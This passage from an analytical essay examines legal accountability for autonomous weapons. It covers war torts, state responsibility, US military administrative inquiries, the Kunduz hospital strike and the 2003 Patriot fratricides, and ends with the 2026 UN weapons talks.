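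Bo agrees with Heller that the gap already exists but does not think the law has to tolerate it. She doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors, because people choose the software's training data and assumptions, and the software in turn influences their decisions. She expects prosecutors to focus less on who launched an attack and more on who failed to supervise it. Courts would then ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk to civilians.

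That would make it easier to prosecute the Harpy's operator or commander, but it is a forecast about how the law will develop. Bo acknowledges that the crime of attacking civilians currently requires direct intent, and when she wrote, there had been no war crimes prosecution over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

### War torts and state responsibility

In 2016 Crootof proposed that a state should be liable for a "war tort" when its autonomous weapon seriously violates IHL. She argues that criminal law deals mainly with moral guilt, while tort law, the law of civil wrongs, regulates useful activities that sometimes injure people. States can compensate victims and change how they use their weapons, which individual soldiers usually cannot do. Crootof said her proposal would mostly clarify existing law, because states are already responsible for serious violations attributable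 to them.

Dickinson takes up that last point as an objection, asking what the new label adds if states are already responsible. She also thinks few courts could hear such claims. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, its jurisdiction is limited, and governments are often reluctant to sue each other. Victims who go to domestic courts may find that the government or its contractors are immune.

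Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that autonomous weapons pose no special problem for state responsibility. A state is responsible for any act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state of mind of the people involved usually doesn't matter unless the rule they broke makes it relevant.

She tests this with an imaginary case in which villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base, carrying machetes to defend themselves. They don't respond to warnings, and the base's automated defence system identifies them as a threat. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without a human check.

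Pacholska finds a breach only in the version without a human check, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The state is responsible because its commander chose to use the weapon that way, and a commander's official acts count as acts of the state. When the sentries confirm the threat, she thinks the state may have broken no rule, because the attack arguably did not violate the principle of distinction if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake.

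The law on such mistakes is unsettled. Some scholars say that any attack on civilians breaches the rule, whatever the attacker believed. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view, including a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had probably destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

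If Pacholska is right about honest mistakes, her answer to the accountability gap is less complete than it first appears. A state could argue that its weapon recognises people in the dark better than any sentry, so relying on it was itself a feasible precaution. The deaths would then count as another honest mistake. Dickinson worries about malfunctions in particular, and Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as an event beyond the state's control, which excuses the state.

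Pacholska suggests treating future weapons that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state. The state would be responsible for what such a weapon did, without anyone having to blame a commander who had used a properly tested system. She acknowledges that no one has ever applied the law this way.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako is more doubtful about state responsibility. He thinks it is difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable acts to a state if no human specifically directed them. Pacholska has the better argument, because a member of the armed forces still decided to deploy the weapon, and Mako does not address attribution on that basis. He is more persuasive about the practical obstacles. Besides immunity, he points out that victims may be unable to obtain evidence about how a weapon works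 if its design and training data are classified.

Crootof's later article, also called "War Torts" (2022), offers a stronger reply to Dickinson. She wrote that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for unintended harm from lawful attacks. She proposed that states pay for civilian injuries from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, whether or not an autonomous weapon was involved. This would add a great deal to existing law, and it would cover Pacholska's villagers even if the commander's mistake was reasonable. But claimants would still need to find a court. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission shows that states can create one after a war, but both governments had to agree to it, and states might be even less willing to agree to pay for lawful attacks.

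A separate question is whether a contractor's acts count as the state's. In *Contractors and Hybrid Warfare* (2024), a chapter on Russia's use of the Wagner Group, a private military company, Dickinson argues that Russia could avoid responsibility for Wagner's conduct because the two may have had no formal contract. She proposes reinterpreting Article 8 of the international rules on state responsibility, which covers people acting under a state's instructions, direction or control. Courts would look at the company's actual ties to the government and at how governmental its work was.

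The approach in her case study could also help if a nominally independent company launched an autonomous weapon for a government, though the case study is not about such weapons. In it, she tries to repair state responsibility, after mainly stressing its limits in the earlier chapters.

### Where Dickinson stands

Dickinson accepts that accountability gaps exist but does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. When she wrote, UN talks had stalled between supporters of a ban and those who preferred to work within existing law, and she said her approach probably fitted better with the second group. Mako wrote in March 2026 that more than 120 countries had endorsed a new treaty, but he thought a binding agreement by that year's deadline was highly unlikely because the major powers opposed it.

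Her case also does not depend on creating new crimes. She mentions that governments might reform international criminal law, and her 2018 chapter on contractors ends with a general call for "new legal regimes", but she does not draft a new offence or endorse punishing negligence.

Dickinson believes that many failures of autonomous weapons will involve no negligence. In those cases, both prosecutions and ordinary tort claims would fail, and disciplining individuals would be hard to justify. The government's main remaining option would be to change how the organisation works.

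## What is administrative accountability, and can it work?

War crimes prosecutions are rare, but armed forces regularly use the investigations, discipline and reforms that Dickinson calls administrative accountability. She complains that people demand "accountability" without saying what they mean. To make the term more precise, she borrows six questions from Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law. The table gives her answers, though the "for what" row is drawn from the legal rules she describes.

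| Question | Criminal law | Administrative accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Usually an individual | An individual, a unit or a whole agency |
| To whom? | The state and its people | Often the public, sometimes the victims |
| For what? | A war crime | Any suspected violation of IHL |
| By what process? | A trial with strict procedures | An investigation, a disciplinary hearing or an expert committee |
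| By what standard? | Usually proof of intent or recklessness | Broader and more flexible standards |
| With what effect? | Prison, sometimes a fine | A reprimand, lost pay, removal from command or new procedures |

Administrative accountability covers very different processes. A disciplinary hearing that can demote a soldier is something like a trial with lighter penalties. A committee that reviews an agency can recommend changes, but it punishes nobody. Dickinson calls both accountability, though the term fits the committee less well because an agency can often ignore its recommendations. By Mashaw's last question, such a review holds the agency to account only if someone has to act on the findings or explain why not.

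### Does international law require it?

Dickinson argues that states already have a duty to provide some form of administrative accountability. In article 1 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect" for the treaty. Article 146 requires them to prosecute the worst violations, called grave breaches, and to suppress all other acts contrary to the Convention. According to the Red Cross's 1958 commentary, they can suppress these other acts through administrative or disciplinary measures. Under article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, states must require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to start disciplinary or criminal action where appropriate.

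Dickinson concludes only that the treaties "could be read" to require some administrative response, and that they leave its form open. Even this reading may be too broad for mistakes in targeting. Most of the Fourth Convention protects civilians in enemy hands, such as people under occupation, while the detailed rules on attacks are in the Protocol. The United States never joined the Protocol, so article 87 binds it only if the article has become customary law. Both treaties also apply mainly to wars between states, which leaves out the American campaign against the Taliban in 2015, the setting of her main example. A duty to suppress breaches also has no effect if a weapon kills civilians without anyone breaking a rule.

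Pentagon policy is firmer. The directive Dickinson cites required personnel to report every credible allegation of a violation promptly, investigate it thoroughly and correct the problem where appropriate. It applied to all violations, not only war crimes. But the Pentagon can rewrite this policy much more easily than it can change a treaty.

### How the American system works

In most cases, the commander responsible for the area or unit first reviews the available evidence and decides whether the allegation is credible. If the allegation needs further inquiry, the Army can open an investigation under Regulation 15-6. A battalion commander or someone more senior appoints an officer who had no part in the incident. That officer gathers sworn statements and routine reports, then recommends corrective action, a criminal investigation or no further action. If credible evidence of a war crime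 emerges, the case is supposed to go to prosecutors.

The mildest corrective measures are counselling, reprimands and extra training. A commander can also end a career through a bad efficiency report, a bar on re-enlistment or a discharge, and can make people pay for losses they caused by negligence. Non-judicial punishment is more severe, and can reduce a service member's rank, take away pay or restrict some liberty. Commanders impose it without a trial under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal code. Inspectors general and expert committees can review the same incident from outside the unit. Canada, Australia and Britain have comparable military inquiries, which mainly establish facts.

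If a Harpy hit a market beside an enemy radar, an officer investigating under Army Regulation 15-6 could soon interview everyone involved, and might learn that the analyst knew about the market but didn't mention it. A prosecutor could do little with that finding, but the commander could order analysts to report market days from then on.

The same officer would struggle to explain why the drone reacted to a faint signal. The explanation might be in software and test records held by the manufacturer, and commanders cannot demote the manufacturer's engineers. This part of the inquiry would need technical experts and a contract that requires the company to cooperate.

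### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship with a human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. The attack killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers. It did not stop immediately when MSF staff alerted the US military. Dickinson uses the case to show what a military can do when it concludes that a violation was not a crime.

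The crew meant to hit a nearby site held by insurgents. They had taken off early, before receiving the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Insurgents fired at the aircraft, which threw its targeting system out of alignment. A video link failed, so senior commanders could not watch. Ground troops confirmed the target without being able to see it. Senior officers had both the no-strike list and the hospital's coordinates, but approved the attack because they did not realise the two matched.

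General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed General William Hickman to investigate under Regulation 15-6. Dickinson writes that the team gathered information over "many months", but her footnote dates its report to 11 November, less than six weeks after the attack. The investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes. Nobody was prosecuted, but sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command. In April 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training before deployment, and the systems that commanders use to follow a battle.

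The reforms addressed problems that a conviction would not have. Imprisoning the pilot, for example, would not have ensured that the next aircraft carried the no-strike list. Dickinson reasonably criticises the *New York Times* for leaving Carter's order out of its report on the punishments. But she describes what he ordered without asking whether it worked, so we learn little from the case about whether hospitals became safer.

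The decision not to prosecute is harder to defend than Dickinson suggests. The *Times* reported that nobody would face charges because investigators had found the attack unintentional. By her own account, recklessness can be enough for a war crime, so the lack of intent did not rule one out. American military law also makes neglect of duty an offence, so prosecutors had an option short of a war crimes charge. The officer who approved the findings commanded the forces that had carried out the attack.

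Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, objected that the process was closed. He wanted a court of inquiry, which the military code already allowed and which could have met in public except when hearing classified evidence. Dickinson treats his proposal as a way to improve administrative accountability. His objection also exposes a problem with her answer to Mashaw's second question. She says that officials would often answer to the public, but the sixteen people disciplined over Kunduz answered to their superiors in private.

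Fidell also wanted to take decisions about prosecution away from commanders, and Congress has since partly done so. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges for certain serious offences, including murder and manslaughter. Congress acted mainly because of sexual assault within the armed forces. Commanders still control administrative inquiries.

### The Patriot accidents

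Dickinson's other main example does involve a weapon with some autonomy. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Depending on its setting, it either waits for an operator to approve a shot or fires by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen.

On 22 March a Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed, and the operator accepted the computer's mistake. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense". According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

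On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Dickinson follows one of two accounts of how this happened, that of the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who says electromagnetic interference probably created a false missile track. The operators meant only to get the system ready, but it was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it was ready.

In Central Command's account, people made the decision to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

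This difference matters for accountability because, if Scharre is right, nobody decided to fire at that moment, which is close to the situation that worries Dickinson. In Central Command's account, people gave an order based on bad information. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, and The Washington Post noted that the summary did not explain how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. Central Command again disciplined nobody. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

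Dickinson also describes an inquiry by Air Force Brigadier General David Edgington. She writes that he blamed a "fighter pilot operating some aspects of the system" for rushing the decision to bomb, but found no crime, negligence or recklessness. She has almost certainly mixed up two accidents, because a Patriot battery has no fighter pilot and does not drop bombs.

The description fits another incident from the same invasion, in which an Air Force F-15 bombed an American military vehicle near Baghdad's airport and killed three soldiers. The Los Angeles Times (2003) listed that attack separately from the Patriot accidents, and AP reported an early Central Command statement about an F-15E and possible friendly fire. Dickinson's source for the Edgington inquiry is a 2005 *New York Times* article whose title refers to "a Botched Attack in Iraq", which also fits a bombing better than a missile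 defence failure. The mistake does not change her main point, because the Patriot inquiries also ended without disciplinary action.

The more useful review came from the Defense Science Board, a standing committee that advises the Pentagon. Its task force, mostly civilian experts, reported in January 2005. It criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor exchange of information between air defence units. It also found that the Patriot relied too heavily on automatic operation and that crews had learned to trust the software. Dickinson says significant reforms followed but does not describe them.

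Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake does not normally violate IHL, so a war crimes court would have had no crime to try, but the board could still examine the Patriot. This is an advantage of administrative accountability, because the fault that killed three airmen could just as easily have brought down an airliner.

### Can the military police itself?

Dickinson accepts that the system has serious weaknesses. Officials have wide discretion over whether to investigate and what to do afterwards, their independence is sometimes doubtful, and much of the process is secret. She replies that these procedures exist and governments have used them, whereas few courts could hear a claim for a war tort. She also thinks officials who investigate violations may come to treat the rules as their own and spread respect for them, creating "a cadre of experts within the government".

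Her earlier research offers some support. For "Military Lawyers on the Battlefield" (2010), Dickinson interviewed uniformed lawyers about their work in Iraq and Afghanistan. She found that they could help troops comply with the law, and that they were more effective when they worked closely with the troops, believed in the rules, had their own chain of authority and could attach consequences to what commanders did. The lawyers were describing their own influence, so they may have overestimated it. Still, the study gives a plausible account of how a legal culture can grow inside an army.

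Events in 2025 showed how much that culture depends on political leaders. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". In March, the Pentagon moved to close its office for reducing civilian harm and the related Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, although Congress had written the centre into law. Both came from a 2022 plan to help commanders prevent civilian deaths and learn from those that happened. They examined harm to civilians whether or not anyone had broken the law, which made them well suited to accidents with autonomous weapons.

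These events are consistent with the 2010 study, which identified independence as one reason military lawyers were effective. But they weaken the 2018 chapter's argument, because a defense secretary can remove experts far more quickly than the system can train them. Dickinson acknowledged in that chapter that administrative accountability depends on officials willing to pursue it, but she was thinking mainly of discretion within the bureaucracy. By 2024 she was working on the danger a president could pose, and her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a forthcoming article called "Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President".

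Her proposal helps even less when a government has no interest in the truth. Any Russian inquiry into the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would depend on the state that launched the drone. In such cases, pressure has to come from other states, foreign courts or the press.

### Her reforms and the UN talks

Dickinson wanted the Pentagon to issue a directive on accountability for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive would explain which kinds of failure fall under IHL and which do not, when individuals should face sanctions, and whether those should be corrective measures or non-judicial punishment. She also wanted the armed services to make their rules consistent with one another, and the government to decide when civilians should lead a review. She called more openness and independence "necessary", but did not say who should appoint the investigators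 or what they should have to publish.

No such directive is publicly known as of early December 2026. Directive 3000.09 mainly covers weapons before they are used, and does not set out what an investigator should do after one has killed the wrong people.

At the international level, Dickinson suggested using the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments could use them to discuss how to improve their own investigations, even if they disagreed about a ban. But the main dispute was still whether to negotiate new binding rules, and it dominated the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

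Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

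The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The text could still include Dickinson's idea of administrative accountability. Governments that reject a ban might agree to investigate failures of autonomous weapons and publish what they learn, since several already run such inquiries. But Russia could block that commitment too.
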